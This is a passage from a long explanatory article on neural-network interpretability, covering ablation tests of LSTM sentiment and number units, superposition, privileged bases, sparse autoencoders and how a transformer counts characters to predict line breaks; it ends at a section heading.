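The missing test is to ablate the sentiment cell while the network reads. One would run the network over held-out Amazon reviews twice, once intact and once with the cell fixed at a neutral value at every step, and compare the losses. The cell's average is probably a poor neutral value, because its final values fall into two clusters and the average would lie between them, where the cell seldom is. A good alternative is to replace the cell's values with those recorded on another review chosen at random. These values would be realistic but uninformative about the current review.

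The average loss over all text would be a poor measure. If one byte in a hundred depends on sentiment, and losing the cell adds a full bit of loss on each of these, the overall loss would rise only from 1.12 to 1.13 bits per byte. The comparison should concentrate on places where sentiment matters, such as the first letter of the word after "This blender is". It also needs a control that applies the same procedure to other cells with values of similar size, because disturbing any active cell will do some damage.

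If ablating the sentiment cell raised the loss in these places far more than ablating the controls did, the network would depend on that cell, even if a retrained classifier can do well without it. If the loss hardly rose, the output layer would be getting sentiment information from many cells, and this one would only be the easiest for a person to read. An intermediate result is quite possible, and it would then be useful to ablate more cells, in order of how well each predicts sentiment, to see how many it takes before the loss levels off.

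Nobody appears to have published this test for the 2017 network, although its weights are public and the test needs no training. The nearest equivalents use transformers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the highest-ranked emotion neurons in each layer to zero. An internal emotion score dropped sharply when the first two to four neurons per layer were zeroed, then barely changed as the number rose to 128. This suggests a few units can dominate, but the score measures the model's internal state, not its predictions.

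*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes removing a single positive–negative direction from a transformer's internal state at every layer and every token. Sentiment classification got worse in three models, while removing random directions of matched size lowered performance by at most 0.88 points. The classifier had been trained on the unaltered state and, unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's, was not retrained. It may have done worse because it had learned to use the missing direction, whether or not the model uses it.

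The removal experiments in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* avoid this problem by scoring the model's own choice between two label words. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, removing the directions associated with emotions lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing an equal amount of random activity. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the difference was 1.10 points. These effects are small, and they come from asking the model about sentiment. The 2017 network was trained only to predict reviews, so the test for it would measure how well it predicts ordinary reviews.

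## Were such units common, and did networks depend on them?

Nobody seems to have published an ablation test of the sentiment cell, but *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports one for another LSTM. The researchers switched off the model's units one at a time and measured how well it still matched verbs to their subjects. Two of the 1,300 units mattered far more than the rest. Around the same time, other researchers found units for tense, brackets, word position and the ends of words in translation networks and in a small character model, but the evidence that the networks depended on these units was mostly weaker.

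### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz and colleagues studied a model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia with no special focus on grammar. The model predicts whole words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and has two LSTM layers of 650 units each.

Lakretz and colleagues tested number agreement, which Elman had also tested in his much smaller networks. After "the boy near the cars", where the nearest noun is plural, the model is correct if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing scores 50%. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and added a set of natural sentences from a 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues.

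Ablating a unit meant fixing its activation at zero. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without units 776 and 988. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence up to the verb | Intact | Unit 776 ablated | Unit 988 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
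| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. No other unit's removal consistently reduced the model's accuracy to around chance on sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb.

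This is much better evidence than the pictures of the quote cell or the overwriting of the sentiment cell. Every unit got the same treatment, so the other 1,298 serve as controls, and the damage can't come merely from disturbing an active unit. Luck across 1,300 attempts doesn't explain the result either, because the sampling error for 600 sentences is only about two points. Lakretz and colleagues also report that their key findings held in networks with other random starting weights and other settings, but they give no figures.

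Average performance on natural sentences can easily hide a unit's role. Ablating the singular unit made little difference on these sentences but reduced the model to near chance on the harder constructed sentences.

### How the number units work

The two units work much like the hand-built quote cell. At the subject, the cell can take a new value, and its gates then keep the nouns between the subject and the verb from changing it. The output gate opens just before the verb.

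The singular unit opens its input gate for singular subjects and then holds a value below −1, and the plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The output layer's weights from each unit fall into two separate groups, one for singular verbs and one for plural verbs. The units depart from the ideal pattern only right after the subject, when the input gate is still slightly open. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

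Ablating either unit did not hurt the model's performance on short sentences, which suggested that the model also stores number elsewhere. To check, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. The probe worked for several words, but once a noun of the opposite number appeared, it was almost always wrong, because the other units now held the number of the latest noun. A probe trained on either number unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

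Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten, of which they tried 1,000. They also observed, but did not measure, that the long-range units were usually right even when the model as a whole chose the wrong verb. The model's mistakes may therefore come from the short-range units overriding the long-range ones.

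### What tells the number units when to hold on

The number units' gates need information about whether the main verb is still to come. Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that could supply this information by training a linear model to predict how many phrases were open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, the count is six at "teachers" and two at "are". They chose examples so that the model couldn't infer the count from a word's position in the sentence. The model explained 85% of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in it.

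Ablating this group reduced accuracy more than ablating random groups of the same size on most of the sentence types with a noun in between. The evidence is weaker than for the number units. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052, and most units in the group showed no pattern that a person could easily describe.

One of them, unit 1150, did. Its value rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops sharply, and it follows this pattern even if another verb comes in between. Compared with the other weights feeding the same gates, its weights into the number units' forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above average, and its weights into their input gates are 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their contents, and Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag".

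The connections are good evidence for this circuit, but the ablation evidence is weaker. Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each unit in turn, and zeroing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce the model to chance. Other units may help set the gates. Zeroing is also a mild intervention on unit 1150, since zero lies between the positive values that make the number units hold their contents and the negative values that make them update.

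A single pair of number units is limited when one subject and its verb come between another subject and its verb. In "The boys that the girl near the cars likes greet the guy", the model must keep track of the number of "boys" while it works out the verb for "girl". A follow-up paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), found that the mechanism fails on some sentences of this kind.

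### Units in translation networks

Translation networks of the time usually had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons in encoders without deciding in advance what they should mean. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents, 15 to translate English into five languages and three to copy it. They assumed that separately trained networks would learn similar things, so they ranked each neuron by how closely its values matched those of some neuron in another network.

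The ranking predicted which neurons the decoder needed. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the 50 highest-ranked of 500 neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by two or three. The encoder ran normally before the erasure, so the other neurons could still carry traces of the erased ones, as in Donnelly and Roegiest's test. But here the decoder wasn't retrained, so the result measures what the decoder relied on.

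Many of the top neurons tracked the position of a word in the sentence. *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) had already found units that track length in translation networks. A network needs something like this to end its output at the right point, but it can have such units and still handle length badly. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) cites a study by Stahlberg and Byrne, who used an exact search to find a model's most probable translation of each sentence. For up to half the sentences in one task, that translation was an empty string. Ordinary search considers only a few candidates and usually misses it.

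Bau and colleagues also tried changing translations by altering neurons at a chosen word. Altering one neuron changed the past tense to the present in 67% of cases and the present to the past in 49%. Altering five neurons changed number (singular or plural) in 37% of cases and grammatical gender in 21%. They conjecture that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, started from grammatical labels instead. They trained a classifier to predict each word's label from the network's state, then ranked neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. They added an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty so that similar neurons would all keep some weight.

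They counted how many neurons made up a quarter of the total weight for each label. The count was only a couple for names of months, but several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The months are a short list of words that a neuron could learn to recognise individually, although the ten words that most strongly activated one "month" neuron included "presidential".

Neurons at the bottom of the ranking also carried information about grammar. A classifier trained on the top tenth of the translation network's neurons labelled 89.1% of English words correctly, compared with 80.6% for one trained on the bottom tenth and 93.5% for one trained on all the neurons. But a rule that gives each word its most frequent label scores 91.6%, so the classifier using all the neurons beat it by less than two points. In two of the twelve comparisons that Dalvi and colleagues report, the rule beat the classifier.

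Removing the network's best neurons for predicting grammatical labels hurt translation less than removing the neurons that recurred across networks, so the network did not depend most on the neurons that were easiest to interpret.

### Do the same units appear in other networks?

The best evidence on bracket-tracking units comes from Bau and colleagues, who measured how well single neurons identified words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets in 15 translation networks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are enclosed with the share of enclosed words that are flagged. In 13 networks, the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76 and the second-best at most 0.44. In the other two, the best neuron scored 0.37 and 0.38, only slightly above the second-best.

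So training often, but not always, produces a specialised bracket neuron, at least in this kind of network. The scores are also well short of perfect, although a neuron with an F1 of 0.6 would still look convincing in a well-chosen passage.

A sentiment cell has also turned up in an ordinary LSTM, so it doesn't depend on the multiplicative design that Radford and colleagues used. Carvalho, in a master's project at the University of Freiburg, trained an LSTM with 2,048 cells on about 65 million Amazon reviews. One cell had a much larger weight than the rest in the sentiment classifier. That cell alone classified 80% of the sentences in the Stanford treebank correctly, compared with 84.8% for all the cells together. In a second LSTM, trained on Wikipedia, he found that one to three cells were enough to identify some parts of speech.

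Other units may be accidents of one training run. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. One unit peaked at the ends of words, and also at the end of a familiar word inside a longer one, such as "according" in "accordingly". Its value had a correlation of only 0.08 with the network's predicted probability that a space came next, so it wasn't simply predicting a space. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez considered themselves "lucky" to have found such an easily interpreted network, and warned that other character models might not have such a unit.

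### Selective units in image classifiers

Some of the strongest doubts about individual units came from computer vision. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are the ones a network needs. They measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

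where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They also found that networks that generalised well depended less on single units than networks that had memorised their training data.

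They cited the sentiment neuron as one of the selective units that had attracted attention, and concluded that studying such units "may be misleading". But none of their networks was recurrent or processed language. They measured selectivity for the classes the network was trained to output, and acknowledged that the result might not apply to units selective for other features, such as an open quotation.

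The average loss also hides damage to individual classes. As Bau and colleagues pointed out, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that some units matter a lot for particular classes. The number units of Lakretz and colleagues are similarly selective. The model depends heavily on them, but only for sentences in which something separates the subject from the verb. Because the model does well on this task with these units intact, they are also evidence that dependence on single units isn't always a sign of poor generalisation.

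### What would a fair count need?

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez were more systematic than Karpathy, whose 5% estimate was an impression from coloured text. For each of their 256 units, they listed the five places in the training text where it was most active and judged by eye whether these had something in common. About 40 units (16%) passed. They discuss only three units, which they selected as some of the more interesting.

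To count such units fairly, a researcher needs to fix a criterion before looking, such as a minimum F1 score for words in brackets, and compare the count with a random baseline. Suppose someone tests 1,300 units against one property and accepts any unit whose match would arise by chance one time in twenty. About 65 units will pass even if none of them tracks the property, and testing more properties will let in more by chance. Running the same procedure with shuffled labels or on an untrained network shows how many to expect. The researcher also needs to choose the units on one text and score them on another, or the scores will be inflated.

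The published counts used very different criteria:

| Study | Units searched | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | 256 | The five strongest contexts look alike to a person | About 40 units |
| Bau and colleagues | 500 in each of 15 networks | One neuron identifies words in brackets much better than the next best | One neuron in each of 13 networks |
| Lakretz and colleagues | 1,300 | Ablation takes verb agreement to around chance | 2 units |

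These figures can't confirm or refute the 5% estimate because they measure different things. Lakretz and colleagues tested only one property. If their model used two units for each of 100 properties, 200 of its 1,300 units, or about 15%, would be interpretable and important, but nobody knows how many such properties there are. The 5% estimate is not unreasonable, but there is no good evidence for it.

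### Features that no direction carries

Counting units also misses properties that a network stores in some other form. Even a linear probe can miss them if no weighted sum of the units reveals them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes this in gated recurrent networks trained to read a sequence of symbols and then repeat it. The smallest networks used a different order of magnitude for each position in the sequence, instead of a different direction.

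Writing the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the single number 0.352 works in a similar way. All three digits are present, but multiplying the number by a fixed weight and adding a constant cannot give the second digit for every sequence. To read the 5, one has to remove the 3 first. Larger networks trained on the same task did have linear representations, so networks may store information this way mainly when they have too few units. Even so, a failed search for a unit or direction does not prove that the network lacks the information.

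## Why would a network give a concept its own unit?

Radford and colleagues called it "an open question" why their network had stored sentiment in such a separate and readable form. They suggested two possible reasons, the LSTM's gates and the usefulness of sentiment for predicting reviews. Later work on other networks added a third possible explanation, that features compete for a limited number of units. A sceptic might add that researchers find single units because they look at units one at a time. All of these explanations could be partly true, but some have better evidence than others.

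### What a review's sentiment is worth in bits

Suppose half of all reviews are favourable and half are hostile, and each review has ten places where the writer passes judgement, such as after "This blender is". At each place, the next word is either praise or criticism. It is praise 90% of the time in a favourable review and 10% of the time in a hostile one.

A network with no record of the sentiment can only give each option a probability of 0.5. It loses 1 bit at each place, or 10 bits over the review. A network that knows the sentiment gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its average loss at each place is

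$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

which comes to 4.7 bits over the review. No network knows the sentiment at the first word, so it has to infer it from the early judgements. That costs at most 1 bit in total, because 1 bit is enough to say which of two equally likely kinds of review this is. Keeping track of sentiment therefore saves at least 4.3 bits per review.

The average review in the Amazon collection is about 460 bytes long, so the saving is about 0.009 bits per byte, less than 1% of the network's loss of 1.12. Still, this is more than the 0.004 that separated two of the networks NVIDIA trained, and it takes up only one number out of 4,096. A record of whether a quotation is open helps prediction in the same way, at every comma or full stop that a closing mark might follow.

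The results on other kinds of text fit this explanation. The network judged the sentiment of reviews well but did poorly on opinions in news text, which it had not been trained to predict.

But this explains only why the state contains sentiment at all, not why one cell holds it.

### Gates that act on one cell at a time

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special. Suppose that a network's state reaches the next layer only through a matrix of weights. Multiplying the state by an invertible matrix $M$ and the next weights by $M^{-1}$ would leave the network's output unchanged, but each unit would hold a different mixture of the original values. Both versions have the same loss, so there is no reason to expect a single unit to mean more than any other direction.

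An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the state by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Rotating first changes the result, so the original units have a special status.

An LSTM's gates also act on each cell separately. In the earlier example, a network tracks quotations with A and brackets with B, each 1 inside and −1 outside. When a bracket closes inside a quotation, B has to go from 1 to −1 while A stays at 1. If A and B each have their own cell, the gates on A's cell hold its value, and B's cell is set to −1 whatever A is.

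If the cells instead hold (A + B)/2 and (A − B)/2, then at the same bracket they have to go from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 inside a quotation, and from 0 and −1 to −1 and 0 outside one. The network must rewrite both cells at every closing bracket, and the right values depend on A, so it has to read A out of the mixture and write it back each time. Errors in this process would add up, much like the leak in the hand-built quote cell.

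This makes Radford and colleagues' suggestion plausible but also shows its limits. The gates make it easier to separate features that change at different times. Two features that always change together could use the same gate values, and the network could mix them with little loss in performance. The gates also don't discourage ten cells from holding copies of the same feature.

### Are random directions just as readable?

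In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already questioned whether individual units were special. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and, for each of several units, collected the test images that activated it most. The images in each set shared some visible property, such as a rounded stroke at the top. Images collected the same way for random directions, each a random weighted sum of units, also shared visible properties. The researchers saw the same in AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, and concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

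They judged a small number of image sets by eye and looked only at the strongest activations. Images that strongly activate any one direction probably resemble each other anyway, at least for handwritten digits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that units and random directions are equivalent, but much better evidence that similarities among a unit's top examples prove very little. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used that method to count about 40 interpretable units in their character model, and it would be useful to know how many random directions would also have passed.

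In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well units matched concepts instead of judging by eye. (This is David Bau, not the Bau of the translation study.) They used images in which people had labelled colours, textures, objects and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. This threshold is lenient, but they report that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

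Applying a random rotation to the 256 units of one AlexNet layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer contains the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, so the network's good performance on its task doesn't by itself explain why its units were readable.

*Network Dissection* is the stronger study because it applies one rule to every direction. The two results are also compatible, since the images that most strongly activate a random direction can look alike without matching a labelled concept.

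Other researchers tested whether the activation function is responsible by running the same rotation experiment on networks with and without one (*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, 2022). Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, an image classifier, but not in a modified version without the activation function. It increased the number in a ConvNeXt, another network without one. These results match what the idea of a privileged basis predicts. The experiment is the closest thing to a direct test, though it used vision models rather than LSTMs.

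Language models show a much weaker effect. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models, most of them transformers. They used some of 627 sentences to match each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on the rest. It averaged 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, and was higher for the original units in all 12 pairs. The original units also matched linguistic features, including ratings of how pleasant a word is, better than rotated ones did. But they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find.

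This was somewhat unexpected, because Elhage and colleagues list the main state of a transformer, the residual stream, among the representations without a privileged basis. De Varda and colleagues mention the training algorithm as one possible cause. Adam, a common choice, scales the update to each weight separately, which may encourage features to line up with units. Radford and colleagues also used Adam, so the gates in their LSTM may not fully explain the sentiment neuron. Separating the two effects would require training the same LSTM with an algorithm that treats all directions alike.

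### More features than units

A network may have many more useful features to represent than it has units. It can represent them using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list.

The simplest case has two features and one unit. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can store the first feature, $x_1$, and always guess the average for the second, $x_2$. Or it can store $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reconstruct $x_1$ as $h$ when $h$ is positive and $x_2$ as $-h$ when $h$ is negative. If only one feature is nonzero, the second method reconstructs both exactly. But if $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3 and the network reconstructs them as 0.3 and 0.

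The average squared errors of the two methods follow from these assumptions:

| How often each feature is active | Unit stores one feature | Both features share the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

If two features matter equally, sharing a unit is better when each is active less than about 57% of the time. If errors on the second feature matter only a tenth as much, sharing is better only below 16%, because it causes errors on the important feature whenever both are active. A feature therefore tends to get its own unit if it is active most of the time or is far more important than the others.

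With more features, Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off using an equation for a network without an activation function:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

$W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features fully. The second rises when directions overlap, because one feature then partly registers as another. In a network without an activation function, the second sum always cancels the gain from representing more features than there are units. ReLU changes this by discarding negative overlap, as it did for $-h$ in the two-feature case.

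They also trained networks to store five features in two units. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. As features become rarer, the least important ones start sharing dimensions first, but eventually the most important ones do too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in a similar toy model, features that occur more often tend to be better represented.

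### Do sentiment and quotations fit the pattern?

Any answer for recurrent language models has to be an inference. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and tiny networks without memory, and they wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Sentiment looks like a feature that would get its own unit. Nearly every review expresses one, and the cell's final values on film reviews fall into two clusters, so the cell is seldom neutral. Another feature stored in the same cell would interfere with sentiment almost all the time. Similarly, every character of a novel is either inside or outside a quotation and has a position in its line. All three features are useful often enough to lower the loss over the whole text.

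One earlier result fits less well with the idea that frequent features get their own units and rare ones share. Dalvi and colleagues' classifier relied on far fewer neurons for names of months than for nouns, the opposite of what one would expect. The comparison may be unfair, since "noun" covers thousands of words that a network has good reason to distinguish. One of the month neurons also responded to "presidential", which does look like sharing.

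Donnelly and Roegiest found that most random sets of 100 cells predicted sentiment better than the sentiment cell. In the toy networks, a feature with its own dimension isn't represented in any of the others. So unless the other cells got all their sentiment information from the sentiment cell, capacity explains why that cell is so clean but not why so many others also carry sentiment.

### Looking for features that no unit carries alone

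The L1 probe penalizes every cell it uses, and text coloured by activation shows one cell at a time, so both methods tend to pick out single cells even when a mixture would work as well. Randomly rotating the activations of the sentiment network's 4,096 cells would be a useful control. Each new coordinate would typically give the sentiment cell a weight of about 1/64. If the best new coordinate still classified about 92% of IMDB reviews correctly, the original cell would not be special. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Karpathy and colleagues report such a comparison.

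A sparse autoencoder is a way to search for directions without assuming that they line up with units. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's state $x$ as a list of feature values $a$, and then to rebuild the state from them:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d a + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The list $a$ is longer than the state, often many times longer. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most feature values at zero for any given text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this L1 penalty as the typical choice and lists alternatives, such as TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest values.

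This penalty applies to the features active at one moment, whereas the L1 probe's penalty applies to the cells behind each feature. A feature spread over 500 units is therefore penalized no more than a feature in one. In the two-feature example, the method could recover both $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the single number $h$, with one feature for positive values and one for negative. It might similarly learn separate features for praise and complaint from the sentiment cell.

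Several comparisons suggest that learned directions are easier for people to interpret than units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored units and directions in an image network by how similar the images that activated each one most strongly were to one another. Directions found by a simple clustering method scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the score was automatic, and it agreed well with human judgements of units only in early layers.

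In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed each of 481 participants nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine that did not, and two new images. Participants chose which new image belonged with the first nine, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network and test | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
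| ResNet-50, contrasting images matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second test matters most for ResNet-50. In the first, people could sometimes succeed just by noticing that only one set showed monkeys. In the second, the researchers chose contrasting images with similar subjects, and the directions' lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points.

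Units still did far better than chance, so they were already quite readable. The study's design may also have favoured the directions. For each unit, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most strongly, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They used non-negative matrix factorisation rather than sparse autoencoders. For language, they cite a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons, but a single author rated all 162 items.

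Sparse autoencoders have since faced the same problem that Szegedy and colleagues raised about units. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real network activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

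These results show that the usual scores don't distinguish good features from nearly random ones, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network uses. The trained features may still be meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) proposes checking the benchmarks by including autoencoders with random or shuffled weights and a perfect one built from the known features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect one well above the others.

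Recent evidence has partly restored the case for single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models describe the model's computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do. In these layers, an activation function acts on each neuron separately. About 100 of the neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to its subjects. Lakretz and colleagues found two units with a comparable role in their LSTM, but they counted only units whose individual removal did severe damage.

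Some neurons may also look like mixtures because people have misidentified what they detect. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Cammarata has proposed that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are generalising across related patterns. For instance, a neuron that responds to both month names and "presidential" might be detecting the language of election reports.

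## How do transformers track quotes, line length and sentiment?

A transformer uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. It has no memory cell that it updates from one token to the next.

Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. An attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's. It uses learned matrices to compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each vector. At token $t$, it gives every token $s$ up to that point a weight, then outputs the weighted average of their values:

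$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,v_s$$

The attention weights add up to 1. Feed-forward layers of neurons between the attention steps process each token's vector separately. An LSTM has to carry a fact forward in its state until the fact is needed, but a transformer can store it in the vector of the token where it arose and retrieve it later with attention.

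### Counting characters to the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within *k* characters, for *k* from 15 to 150. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

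This task is harder than the one the LSTM's line counter helps with. The lines in the *War and Peace* file are all about 70 characters long, so training could build the width into the network's weights. Haiku has to infer the width from the preceding lines. It also reads tokens, which average about 4.5 characters, and its input doesn't include their lengths. In the main example, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42 so far. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should break the line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted.

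The first step is to count the characters since the last line break. Each token's input vector already reflects the token's length, and attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified head. Suppose it gives every token since the last line break a weight of 0.05 and the line break the remaining weight. The line break has a value of zero, and every other token has a value equal to its length. After "Four score and seven years", whose tokens have 4, 6, 4, 6 and 6 characters, the head outputs 0.05 × 26 = 1.3. It can count up to 20 tokens, at which point the line break's weight reaches zero.

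The real heads are cruder and share the work. One of them attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. In effect it multiplies a number of tokens by a typical length of four characters, then corrects for whether the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. The combined output of five such heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. (R² is the share of the variation in the count that the prediction explains.)

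Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's residual stream over all tokens with the same count of characters so far in the line, for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, similar to a helix, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. Ten features from a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, cover the curve in overlapping ranges that widen as the count grows. For example, one feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and the next to about 45 to 65.

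A single direction can also predict the count well, with an R² of 0.985. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model uses a curve because a curve in several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart without any of the vectors becoming very long. Fitting 150 positions along a straight line would require either very large values at one end or gaps so small that neighbours would be hard to distinguish.

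The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on the line-break tokens. An attention score is a sum of products, and a curve makes it possible to compare two positions by multiplying. Suppose the model places count *i* at an angle of 2.4*i* degrees on a circle and width *k* at 2.4*k* degrees. A head that turns the count forward by five steps then computes the score

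$$\cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

The attention head's score is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. For a character count of 45, the score is 1 on a 50-character line and 0.31 on an 80-character line. If the model stored the count and the width as plain numbers, the head would multiply 45 by 50 or by 80, and the score would be higher on the 80-character line, which has more room left.

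Haiku has heads that do this on the actual curve, in sets of about three with different offsets. A single head gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain, but the sum of the set's outputs distinguishes all the values in the range that matters.

Finally, the model compares the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the word it predicts next. Late in the network, it represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a weighted sum can indicate whether the word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a sum from average activations and tested it on real tokens. Given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it should not, the sum ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong word.

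### Changing the count and distracting the heads

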